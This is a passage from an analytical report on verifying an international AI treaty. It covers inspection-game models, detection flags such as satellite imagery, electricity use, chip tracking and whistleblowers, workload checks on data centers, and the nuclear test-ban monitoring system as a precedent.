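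In other models, the time to detection also matters. Avenhaus and Krieger (2011), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, consider a nuclear facility that receives two surprise visits during the year and a thorough check at the end that always finds a breach. The operator's gain grows with every day the breach goes undetected. Without surprise visits, the penalty must exceed the gain from a full undetected year to deter a breach. Two accurate visits reduce the required penalty to a third of the year's gain, and two visits that each miss half of all breaches reduce it to a half. False alarms barely change the best dates for the visits, and Avenhaus and Krieger conclude that planners can ignore them when setting those dates.

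Deterrence works here even though the operator sees the visits, because the final check is certain. An AI treaty could use the same principle only if evidence of a training run survived long enough for someone to check it.

### Cheats who fear exposure

A *covert adversary* is a cheat who wants above all not to be caught. The idea comes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Cankaya applies it to data centers in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An adversary who doesn't mind exposure can keep attacking a monitoring system until something works, but a covert adversary has to succeed every time, so defenders can manage with much less than perfect security.

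In Cankaya's design, devices on the data center's network record its traffic and give the verifier only cryptographic fingerprints, which would reveal any later change to the records. The verifier then picks records at random, and equipment inside the facility checks them without releasing their contents. The host must therefore decide whether to cheat before it knows which records the verifier will pick, like a state that cannot see the visits. If the verifier checks 1% of all computing jobs and always recognises a forbidden one, a host that runs 300 forbidden jobs has about a 95% chance of being caught, compared with 1% for a host that runs only one.

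This protection works only if a mismatch leads to blame. Cankaya warns that a failed check could come from cheating, a random hardware error or a fault in the checking software. A host that can blame a malfunction has less to fear, but if the verifier treats every fault as a violation, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree beforehand on a procedure of increasingly detailed disclosure that ends with a finding of either error or malice. The design leaves the details of that procedure open, and it would do little against a government that no longer minds exposure because it is about to leave the treaty.

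### Visits that no flag triggers

The detection rates of 72%, 28% and 52% are averages, and a state that adapts will look for the way of cheating that is least likely to be detected. The stricter flag misses 30% of breaches. If inspectors visit only after a flag, a state that can reliably stay within that 30% runs no risk of being caught, and no penalty will deter it. Random visits keep that risk above zero.

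Visiting unflagged sites doesn't raise the chance of detecting a breach there much. Suppose the secretariat keeps 5 of its 20 visits for the roughly 979 sites without a flag. A breach at one of them then has a 0.4% chance of detection, which deters only a state that would lose more than 240 times as much if caught as it would gain if not. With 15 visits left for flagged sites, the stricter flag's detection rate falls from 52% to 39%, and the largest gain it deters falls from 1.1 to 0.65 times d, the state's loss if caught.

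The five visits deter violations better if inspectors concentrate them on fewer sites. Avenhaus notes that earlier arms control research recommended more effort where violations are more profitable, and predicted that violations would be concentrated there too. If the secretariat chooses at random among the 50 largest unflagged sites, the chance of detection at each is 8%, and the penalty needs to be only 11.5 times the gain from a violation. Whether this justifies weaker coverage of flagged sites depends on how easily states can avoid a flag.

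A random visit also has to be unpredictable in practice. Munich's ticket inspectors checked passengers about as often as the theory recommended, yet a newspaper reported in 1997 that their fines covered only about half their cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised them in time.

Random selection works best for declared facilities, because inspectors cannot randomly pick a building that is not on a list. They could choose from a wider list, such as all large users of electricity, but most of those sites would have nothing to do with AI. Deterring undeclared facilities therefore depends mainly on warning signs that flag specific sites for inspection.

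### Just below the threshold

Suppose the treaty announces that inspectors will visit every undeclared hall that draws more than a certain amount of power, and no others. A violator then has a reason to stay slightly below the limit, or to divide the work among several halls that each stay below it. As more violators do this, halls just under the limit become more suspicious than the original statistics implied.

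Keeping the limit secret helps for a while, but states can learn from the pattern of past visits, and a secret rule invites accusations of bias. Maschler's result suggests publishing odds that rise gradually. If a visit finds 80% of breaches, the deterrence condition gives the lowest probability of a visit that would deter each size of breach:

| Gain from the breach, compared with the loss if caught | Lowest visit probability that deters it |
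|---|---|
| 0.05 times | 6% |
| 0.25 times | 25% |
| Equal | 63% |
| 4 times | 100% |

Even a state that knew this schedule could not make itself safe by staying just below a threshold. But the schedule may require more visits than the quota allows. And if a state's gain from cheating is more than four times its loss from being caught, even a guaranteed visit would not deter it.

### Decoys

A state can also interfere with the flags. In his memorandum, Dresher already warned that someone might tamper with the set of items that inspectors sample from. A decoy is a compliant site that its owner makes look suspicious, hoping inspectors will waste a visit on it.

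The stricter flag marks about 21 sites, so 20 visits cover almost all of them. Twenty decoys would raise the number of flagged sites to 41 and lower the detection rate from 52% to 27%. Inspections would then deter only violations whose gain is below 0.37 times d. In Dresher's two-period game, the inspector has only one visit, so a decoy that draws it in the first period leaves the state free to cheat in the second.

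Clarification requests make decoys harder to use. If the state explains a decoy site convincingly, inspectors have no reason to visit, and the decoy fails. To draw a visit, the state has to give poor answers and accept the suspicion that follows. The treaty could also exempt a visit from the quota when the host fails to answer a request, or give each state its own quota so that decoys in one country don't use up visits meant for another.

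### Where real states differ from the models

The numerical results depend on g and d, which inspectors will rarely know, because a government that believes it is losing an AI race may value a breach far more than outsiders suppose. Improving detection can still help without exact figures. If some members would gain 0.3 times what they would lose and others 0.8 times, raising D from 28% to 52% deters the second group as well. Von Stengel shows that the best schedule of visits does not depend on how many breaches the state intends, or on whether the inspector knows about earlier ones, provided that the penalty is proportional to the gain from each breach.

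The models also assume that punishment follows detection. If a violator's allies can block the penalty half the time, and the violator then keeps what it gained, a detection rate of 52% deters no better than one of 26%. The limit on g falls from 1.1d to about 0.35d. Adding inspectors cannot make up for this if the council is unwilling to act on their findings.

Small changes in the rules can also change the best strategies considerably. Avenhaus and Krieger found that it mattered whether inspectors could raise a false alarm after a breach, and whether the violator was free to do nothing. They add that serious applications of game theory are still rare, and that verification systems other than the nuclear one have made little use of these models. The reasons for keeping visits unpredictable are therefore better guidance for a treaty than the exact odds in this section.

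## What remote signs and inspectors can establish at an AI facility

The examples so far assumed a flag that catches 90% of breaches and wrongly marks 5% of compliant sites. Nobody appears to have measured either rate for any flag an AI treaty could use. Published case studies, engineering estimates and lists of methods together show roughly what each method can establish.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) gave an early list of ten methods in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. A state can use five of them without the suspect's permission: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three more require visits to data centers, chip factories or AI developers, and the last two require special features in the chips. For each method, they gave precedents from other fields and an example of how a state might evade it, but they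 tested none of them on AI sites. They presented the list as a first step, and later work has examined in more detail how well the methods work as sites get smaller.

### Satellite photographs

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is the most detailed public assessment of ordinary satellite photographs. Written by a trained imagery analyst, it describes how a large data center looks from above and compares images of two known sites with what companies and a local utility had announced. The typical signs are a very large flat-roofed hall, a substation, rows of backup generators, and cooling equipment with big circular fans. A hall of the same size surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse.

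The first site was in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna was building a 100-megawatt data center. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before showed disturbed earth inside a marked perimeter. On 21 April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel did not seem close to completion until August. The analyst allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

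The second site was Colossus, the xAI data center in Memphis, which has about 200,000 AI chips. The analyst identified three substations. The utility had already published a capacity of 150 megawatts for one, and the analyst inferred a similar capacity for another because it was about the same size. A later announcement by the utility broadly confirmed this. The research group Epoch AI estimates a site's total power from its cooling equipment, and its estimate for Colossus was between 200 and 500 megawatts. The published figure was 300 megawatts.

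The low and high estimates differ by 300 megawatts. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a cluster of 5,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, needs about 6 megawatts, so the difference could power 250,000 chips. An analyst could confirm that Colossus is enormous and still miss tens of thousands of extra chips inside it.

Aerial photographs revealed a breach of local rules in Memphis. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but the photographs, taken in spring 2025, showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The check worked because the location was publicly known and the rule concerned large outdoor objects.

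Neither case shows whether satellites can find an undeclared site. The analyst knew beforehand that both were data centers, so the study cannot provide a false alarm rate or detection rate. According to the study, photographs are also poorly suited to finding unknown data centers. Some buildings look too generic to identify, some have their substations or cooling equipment indoors, and smaller data centers often share a building with other businesses. Photographs from above cannot show the chips inside a finished hall.

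Scher and Thiergart, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. Some of the newest AI chips need liquid cooling, which might look different from outside, but Scher and Thiergart expect that a determined state could hide the difference. They also cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data center electricity went to work other than AI. If that is right, even perfect detection of data centers would mostly find computing that an AI treaty does not cover.

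### Heat and electricity

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, which infrared sensors on satellites can measure. Wasil and colleagues thought this a particularly promising way to find concealed sites, because heat is difficult to mask. Commercial sensors have improved since then. HotSat-2, which the imagery company SatVu launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists study suggests that signs of a working data center would probably be visible at that resolution, but leaves testing this to future research.

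Electricity records measure the same activity more directly. Analysts can use a site's power use to estimate how much computation it could have performed, although Wasil and colleagues warned that such rough estimates may reveal only large violations. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that hospitals, cold stores and telecom offices can have electricity demand similar to that of smaller AI facilities.

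A hot roof and a large electricity bill are therefore almost the same piece of evidence, though one can appear without the other. A site that generates its own power, as Colossus partly did, may not appear in the grid's records even though its roof and generators give off heat.

### Shipments, payments and insiders

Customs records show where chips cross borders. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for imports far beyond what a country's declared sites need, which is how the secretariat in the invented case noticed that 8,000 chips were missing. But missing chips may be in warehouses, broken or sold to buyers in other countries, so a gap between imports and declared needs doesn't show that anyone has assembled them into a working cluster.

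Existing counts of AI chips have large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Epoch AI identified the buildings for only about 3 million chips, or 15% of the total. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so a treaty secretariat with legal powers should do better.

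Banks could report unusual purchases of AI hardware as they now report suspected money laundering. Wasil and colleagues cite an American case in which one bank's report exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. An illegal AI project would be harder to recognise, because cloud companies and universities also spend heavily on computers. Baker and colleagues treat financial audits as a supplement to stronger evidence.

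Unlike the other flags, an insider can describe what the chips are doing. A United Nations brief (2025) lists whistleblower protection as one of four routes to verifying frontier AI, alongside audits, software records and hardware. The American securities regulator already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their fraud reports. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three informants at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million.

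No one knows how often insiders would report a secret AI project. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in papers on well-known models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. If each staff member independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, a project with 300 people would have a 95% chance of exposure, but one with 30 people would have only a 26% chance. A government would choose those 30 for their loyalty, which would lower the odds further. Such small teams may become practical as AI systems take over engineering work. Employees who misunderstand the work or hold a grudge could also make false reports.

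| Flag | What it measures | Innocent activity that looks similar | Evidence of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | Buildings, substations and cooling equipment | Warehouses, ordinary data centers | Case studies of two known sites |
| Infrared images | Heat from roofs and equipment | Factories, cryptocurrency mines | Test left to future research |
| Electricity records | Power use | Factories, hospitals, cold stores | Rough estimates for large sites |
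| Chip shipments | Chips sold or imported | Resale, spares, storage | 78% of chips traced to an owner |
| Financial records | Large purchases | Ordinary investment in computing | Precedents from other crimes |
| Whistleblowers | What insiders know | Mistakes, grudges | Precedents from other crimes |

None of the studies behind this table reports a false alarm rate or a detection rate.

### Large sites and scattered ones

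Koopmanschap and Barten say that satellites can reliably detect facilities that draw about 10 megawatts or more, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. The 8,000 missing chips in the invented case would need between 8 and 10 megawatts, so the hall outside the provincial town was at or just below the 10-megawatt limit.

A violator could also divide the work among distant sites. Developers have usually trained large models in one data center or a few, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. *Distributed training* reduces how much they exchange, so distant sites can train the same model. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a 100,000-chip run split across 20 sites, each with 5,000 chips and drawing about as much power as 5,500 American homes. They argue that a state could easily afford this even if the split made the run 30% more expensive.

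How well this works at the largest scale was still uncertain when *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) was written. The paper assumes that it will work with little loss of efficiency. This is one of four deliberately pessimistic assumptions, made so that any verification scheme the paper recommends would still work if the assumption turned out to be true.

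Splitting a run across more sites gives the violator more chances of being discovered. If each of 20 small sites had an independent 10% chance of raising a flag, the chance of at least one flag would be 88%. But a single correct flag could be lost among the false ones, which numbered about 1,500 in the earlier example of small sites. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblowers and chip records to work better than satellites for detecting scattered sites.

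Smaller sites are also starting to matter. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that, each year, better training methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to about a third, and new chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt. Together these reduce the power needed almost fivefold each year. A training run that fills a 100-megawatt site today would fit into 10 megawatts in about eighteen months if the violator could buy the newest chips, or in about two years with the old ones. The estimates date from 2024, and the actual pace could be faster or slower. Still, a treaty that relied on satellites alone would lose coverage each year for as long as its limits stayed relevant.

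### Searching for sites or tracking chips

Scher and Thiergart conclude that a treaty should focus on tracking AI chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers. Small clusters are hard to detect, and most data centers contain no AI chips. Some of those without AI chips hold sensitive government networks, so inspecting every data center would cause needless disputes. But the chip industry has very few places to watch. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, and only one company, ASML, makes the lithography machines they need. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three companies produce the fast memory these chips require.

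Inspectors could record each chip at the factory, then use visits and security cameras to check that it stays in a declared building. A more ambitious method would have the chip report its location. Servers in known places would send it signals and time its replies, since a distant chip cannot answer as fast as a near one. The method depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

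Tracking works much better for new chips than for the 20 million already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip went to a monitored site, a search for hidden chips would be necessary only when the agreement began. That search would still be very hard if states had sold or hidden chips during the negotiations. They also leave out consumer graphics chips, which sell in far greater numbers and would be much harder to track if they became useful for large training runs.

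The two approaches also provide different information. Chip records can show that 8,000 chips are missing, but not necessarily where they are, which an inspector needs to know. Scher and Thiergart trust chip tracking more, but accept that an agreement would probably benefit from both methods.

### Are undeclared chips in the building?

Inspectors can verify how much hardware a facility holds more reliably than anything else about it. They open the racks, read the serial numbers and compare them with the declared inventory. Scher and Thiergart think such counts could begin immediately, since they require access but no new technology.

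Inspectors wouldn't have to open every rack to check a host's claim. Suppose a host claims that a hall contains 1,000 racks of cryptocurrency machines, but 250 of them hold AI chips. If inspectors open 10 racks at random, they have a 94% chance of finding at least one with AI chips. If only 25 racks hold AI chips, the chance drops to 22%, and the inspectors would need to open about 100 racks to raise it above 90%.

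Random sampling fails if some racks are in a room the inspectors don't know about. Nuclear inspectors address this with *design information verification*: they compare a plant with its drawings and visit during construction to look for hidden rooms and piping. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centers. Old satellite images could help, because those taken before the roof went on may show how many rows of racks the builders planned. An undeclared hall would have no agreed drawings, so inspectors would have to measure the building themselves.

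A host with enough warning could remove the chips before inspectors arrive. That would leave power and cooling equipment far too large for whatever remained, which is suspicious but does not prove that the chips were ever there.

### Are the chips running?

An inspector with a power meter can tell whether chips are busy during the visit. Finding out what they did last month requires records, and a bill from an independent electricity company is better evidence than the host's own logs. Running 8,000 H100s continuously for 90 days would use about 21 gigawatt-hours, too much for the facility to have been idle.

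Electricity use also puts a rough upper limit on how much computation took place. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format commonly used for training. At 40% of that speed, a plausible rate for a large run, 8,000 of them would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. Wasil and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2024 at around 10²⁵. So the electricity bill could show that the hall had enough capacity for a forbidden run, but not that one took place.

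Cables are another clue, because chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions separately. Scher and Thiergart propose a rule based on this difference. A group of, say, 128 chips would have fast connections to each other but only a slow link to the rest of the building, enough for the text going in and out but too slow for large-scale training. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code, and Scher and Thiergart think the rule would require only minor changes to existing equipment.

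### What did the chips compute?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. A training run produces a file, which the host can copy to another country before erasing the original, all before inspectors arrive. The chips keep no lasting record of past computations unless someone set up a system to log them.

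Logs can help, but the host can edit them. Re-running some of the work is a stronger check. The host hands over the code, the data and saved copies of the model from different stages of training. The verifier randomly picks a stretch of training between two saved copies, repeats it and checks whether the result matches the later copy.

A match shows that the declared work is probably genuine, but the chips could also have done other work. Inspectors therefore need *compute accounting*, which compares the amount of confirmed work with the most the chips could have done. Suppose a treaty forbids unreported runs above 10²⁵ operations, and the chips could have performed 2.5 × 10²⁵. If re-running confirms jobs that account for at least 1.5 × 10²⁵, the remainder is too small for a violation at that site, and the inspectors don't need to know what it was.

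Small percentage errors matter more at large sites. At a 300-megawatt data center, a 5% error in the power measurements leaves 15 megawatts unexplained, more than the whole invented hall would use. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that accounting from outside the chips suits only agreements that can tolerate significant margins of error. They also warn that a host might engineer data and code that pass a re-run even though the claimed work never happened.

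Even when the host is honest, re-running an AI job can give slightly different results, so the verifier has to accept near matches, and a cheat can exploit that tolerance. Re-running also requires a place that both sides trust with the host's most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that the parties build and guard together, where a program checks the host's data and releases only the verdict.

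Some evidence of copying would survive if recording equipment had been installed on the site's network in advance under the treaty. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would fingerprint the traffic on every cable connecting a cluster to the outside world. The device is meant to make it infeasible to send a secret job's results out unnoticed, though it would not stop the job from running.

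An undeclared hall would have no such device, no earlier fingerprints and perhaps no logs. A challenge inspection there could usually establish whether AI chips were present and often whether they had been running, but rarely what they had computed. A treaty could avoid much of this problem by making it a breach not to declare a large cluster, whatever its chips had been doing.

### Six layers of evidence

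Since every method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of verification. Each layer should eventually be able to confirm on its own that declared work happened as described, test whether that work followed the rules, and rule out both other work at known sites and the existence of hidden sites.

| Layer | How it provides evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | Possible flaws or tampering by the maker |
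| Network taps | Devices record data moving between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
| Power and other sensors | Readings show whether declared work explains the chips' activity | Wide margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Staff may lie successfully |
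| National intelligence | States use spies and intercepted communications | Other states cannot easily confirm it |

The layers strengthen each other. A government would need engineers to tamper with a sensor or alter a chip's design, and any of them might reveal it. Baker and colleagues class inspections of suspected secret sites as a supplement to the six layers, because someone has to find the site first. Inspectors may never visit scattered clusters or well-hidden buildings.

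Records signed by the chips would be the most precise evidence, but they depend on hardware with a poor security history. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. A flaw in a chip's design often cannot be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

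Researchers disagree about whether to rely on the security features of AI chips. One of the two systems that Harack and colleagues recommend uses features already present in leading chips, so it could be started quickly. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft from 2026, argues that the field should largely give up on building processors that two rival states can both trust. In its design, each side uses its own equipment to check the other's, and the only parts both must trust are simple optical components with no programmable logic. This second approach seems safer against a hostile government, but it needs guards, cameras and new equipment at every site.

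### Tools that exist in 2026 and tools still on paper

Inspectors could now use the simplest methods, which are chip counts, security cameras, electricity meters and interviews. Other industries or treaties have used these for years. Chips are also on sale with *confidential computing*, which lets a program work on data without showing it to the computer's owner. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this technology in a pilot with the developer Anthropic and the software organisation OpenMined, running safety tests on a model while keeping both sides' information private. The parties in that pilot were cooperating, but the technology's security flaws matter much more when one party is a hostile state.

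Tools for checking what a whole cluster computed are at the prototype stage. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The company Lucid Computing runs a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. The field is still small, and *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers working to produce trustworthy evidence about AI systems.

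Other tools are still proposals. Cankaya and colleagues have specified their network device but not built it, and they expect that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. Nobody has built the neutral data center. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write that limits on training computation rest on developers' own reports, since no technical method for verifying training yet exists. They favour zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical way to show that a calculation was correct without revealing its contents. Other analysts consider these impractical for the largest models, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues disagree.

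In 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centers compute, but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. Equipment outside the chips might be ready after several months of focused work, but new security features inside chips would take years to reach enough of the world's computers. In July 2026, according to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on such tools.

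Nearly all of this research concerns sites the verifier already knows about. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared computing from their device's scope, and the draft on mutually trusted chips treats it as a separate problem that may need a political solution more than a technical one. Better workload checks would make it harder to cheat at declared sites, which gives a violator more reason to build an undeclared site.

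Workload checks also lack measured error rates. The system in the draft is expected to screen millions of jobs a day, so even if only one honest job in a million failed by accident, inspectors would have several false alarms to investigate every day. The draft proposes testing the equipment first to find out which harmless faults are typical, then agreeing on how many to tolerate. Lucid's opponents are supposed to publish their results, including the failures, which could provide some of the first measured rates.

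## Nuclear test monitoring as a working model

Scientists have looked for secret nuclear tests since the 1950s, and their present system has the same stages as the plan for AI: remote monitoring, clarification requests and on-site inspection. Remote monitoring has worked for years, but inspectors have only held rehearsals, because the treaty that would authorize inspections is not in force.

### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

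An underground explosion sends waves through the rock, much as an earthquake does. Compression waves arrive first, then slower shear waves, then waves that travel along the surface. At a station a few hundred kilometres away, each second between the first compression wave and the first shear wave corresponds to about eight kilometres of distance, so a gap of 25 seconds puts the source roughly 200 kilometres away. Analysts combine arrival times from several stations to work out the event's location, time and depth.

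Analysts can identify many seismic events as earthquakes by their depth alone, since nobody can dig a test shaft 30 kilometres down. For shallower events, they look at the shape of the signal. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so every station should first record a push. In an earthquake, the two sides of a fault slide past each other, and some stations first record a pull. An explosion also tends to produce much weaker surface waves than an earthquake with equally strong compression waves.

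Small events are harder to classify. Background noise can swamp the surface waves and hide the direction of the first movement, and without nearby stations the depth estimate may be little better than a guess. Earthquakes also become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so analysts who want to catch smaller tests must sort through many more earthquakes using worse evidence.

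Around 1960, American scientists also knew very little about earthquakes in the Soviet Union. President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, said this was why automatic recording stations could not replace inspections, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a guide to State Department documents from the period. An analyst who doesn't know what a region's ordinary earthquakes look like will struggle to recognise an unusual one.

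A government could also muffle a secret test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which is called *decoupling*. Daley writes that the effect was real, but its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces a tester would leave. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to cheating, while supporters stressed the difficulty of decoupling and the consequences of being caught.

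### Three visits or seven

On-site inspections were meant to resolve events that remained ambiguous. The Harvard Crimson reported in March 1963 that the US government believed a country could conceal underground tests below five kilotons, about a third as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and considered seven inspections a year necessary to rule them out.

Seven visits a year might have deterred cheating, even though they would not have covered every ambiguous event. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 events a year stayed ambiguous, and that inspectors chose among them at random and always recognised a test. Seven visits would then catch a given test 10% of the time, and three would catch it about 4% of the time. By the deterrence condition for inspection games, a government would comply if its loss from getting caught were more than 9 times its gain from a secret test under seven visits,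 or more than 22 times under three. If better seismology cut the ambiguous events to 30, three visits would deter as well as seven did with 70 events. The right number of visits therefore depended on how many events would stay ambiguous, which neither government could predict well.

Politics shaped the bargaining more than seismology did. Khrushchev often said that three inspections a year were enough and that more would amount to spying. In 1961 his negotiators wanted a veto over any inspection. By August 1962 the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, thought haggling over numbers was useless, because Soviet officials had repeatedly said they would accept no inspections.

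A misunderstanding then revived the talks. The American negotiator Arthur Dean had discussed figures informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting what Soviet officials took to be Dean's offer of two to four inspections a year. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, only two of which had to be in areas without earthquakes, and an aide who was present agreed. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) welcomed Khrushchev's suggestions but told him that Dean had mentioned eight to ten. The Soviet side kept referring to the lower figure. In April 1963 the State Department was still telling its ambassador how to respond, as the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* shows.

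The two sides met ten times between 14 and 31 January 1963 and exchanged some useful technical information. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* describes a Soviet list of 73 permanent seismic stations, an American list of proposed sites for automatic stations on Soviet territory, and measurements of background noise from both sides. The Soviet delegation ended the talks at the last meeting. American officials read this as a tactic to pressure them in a larger forum, and thought Moscow still wanted a treaty.

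By then Washington had come down to seven inspections a year. In April the American and British ambassadors reportedly offered Khrushchev a fixed total to use over seven years. Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report from the time, put the total at 30, or about 4.3 a year, which was closer to the Soviet figure than to the American one. A fixed total would have let inspectors save visits for a year with many doubtful events. When the final round of talks opened in July, Khrushchev refused any inspections.

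Within about four months, the Western figure had fallen from at least eight to about four. Better detection may explain part of that, and The Harvard Crimson argued that recent advances had made the American demand look unwarranted. But changes in seismology don't explain why Moscow went from accepting no visits to two or three and back to none within a year.

The treaty the three governments signed on 5 August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater, but not underground. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. American officials had already begun preparing larger underground tests in August.

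### The network

Before there was a complete ban, the Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later built into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 and bans all nuclear explosions. Daley cites the group as evidence that shared technical testing can come before political agreement.

The treaty provides for 170 seismic stations. Fifty send data continuously, and the other 120 supply it on request, according to the protocol in the U.S. Department of State's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. The treaty also provides for 11 stations that detect underwater sound, 60 that detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and 80 that sample the air for radioactive material. Air sampling is important because seismometers cannot distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same size. The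 treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO (2025), reports that 307 of a planned 337 facilities, including laboratories, have passed certification.

Staff at the organisation's data centre screen out events that look natural or non-nuclear and publish a score for how well each event fits the criteria. They do not decide whether an event was a nuclear test, because the treaty reserves that judgement for governments. A government can also supply its own screening criteria and have the staff apply them free of charge. The likelihood-ratio rule would let an AI treaty divide the work between analysts and council in the same way.

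Robert Floyd, the organisation's head, says the network can detect explosions equal to 500 tons of TNT or more (Namibian Broadcasting Corporation, 2026). That is about a thirtieth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, though a larger test could escape detection if it were muffled in a cavity. The network detected all six known tests by North Korea, which has never signed the treaty, between 2006 and 2017, but a test that stayed secret would not be in that count.

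### From a signal to a visit

Under the treaty's text, as published by the Department of Justice Canada, a government can base an inspection request on data from the network, technical information from its national technical means, or both. An engineer's tip might lead a government to look harder, but on this wording it could not support a request by itself.

According to *Article IV*, the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the American commentary on the treaty, some negotiators wanted to exclude national intelligence because the few states with the best satellites could use it selectively. The United States insisted on keeping it.

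The request must give the event's estimated place and time, with margins of error, and include all the supporting data. Whenever possible, governments should first try to clear up the matter by asking about it, though they may skip this step if they explain why. A state that is asked has 48 hours to answer. Open Nuclear Network (2024) argues that this clarification procedure has received far less attention than the sensors or the inspections.

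After a government requests an inspection, the deadlines are short:

| Step | Latest time |
|---|---|
| The organisation's head informs the accused state | 6 hours after the request |
| The accused state answers questions about the event | 72 hours after it receives them |
| The council votes | 96 hours after the request |
| Inspectors reach the country | 6 days after the request |
| Inspectors start work in the search area | 72 hours after they arrive |
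| Inspectors send a progress report | 25 days after approval |
| The inspection ends | 60 days after approval, or 130 with an extension |

If the accused state receives the questions six hours after the request and takes all the time it is allowed to reply, council members have 18 hours to study the answer before they must vote. In the invented AI case, the ministry took three weeks to reply.

Approving an inspection takes at least 30 votes from a council of 51, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Six world regions share the seats, and in the CTBTO's copy of the treaty no region has more than ten. The three largest regions together have 29, so a request needs support from at least four regions. A government that wants to stop an inspection needs 22 members not to vote yes.

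The treaty requires a vote in favour to start an inspection, but once inspectors are in the country and have submitted their progress report, the inspection continues unless a majority of the whole council, 26 members, votes within 72 hours to stop it. This combination of rules also matters for preventing abuse. Drilling and any extension beyond 60 days each need 26 votes in favour.

The search area must be a single block of no more than 1,000 square kilometres, and no more than 50 kilometres across in any direction. A circle of that size has a radius of about 18 kilometres, so the seismic location estimate must be at least that accurate for inspectors to search the right place. The team can have up to 40 people, not counting extra staff during drilling, and none may come from the accusing or the accused state. Inspectors should start with the least intrusive methods. The host can protect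 sensitive places under managed access, but must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way.

Speed matters because some of the evidence decays. Xenon-133, a radioactive gas that a nuclear explosion produces, has a half-life of about five days. If a government requested an inspection on the day of a test, about 30% of the gas would be left when inspectors started work nine days later, and less than a thousandth after 60 days. Argon-37, which forms when neutrons from the explosion strike calcium in the rock, lasts longer, with a half-life of 35 days. Aftershocks, which can lead inspectors to the site of the explosion, also fade.

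These rules have never been applied to a real suspicion because the treaty is not yet in force. It takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and as of November 2025 nine had not, including the United States, China and Russia. Until they do, nobody can request an inspection under it.

### Rehearsals in Kazakhstan, Jordan and Namibia

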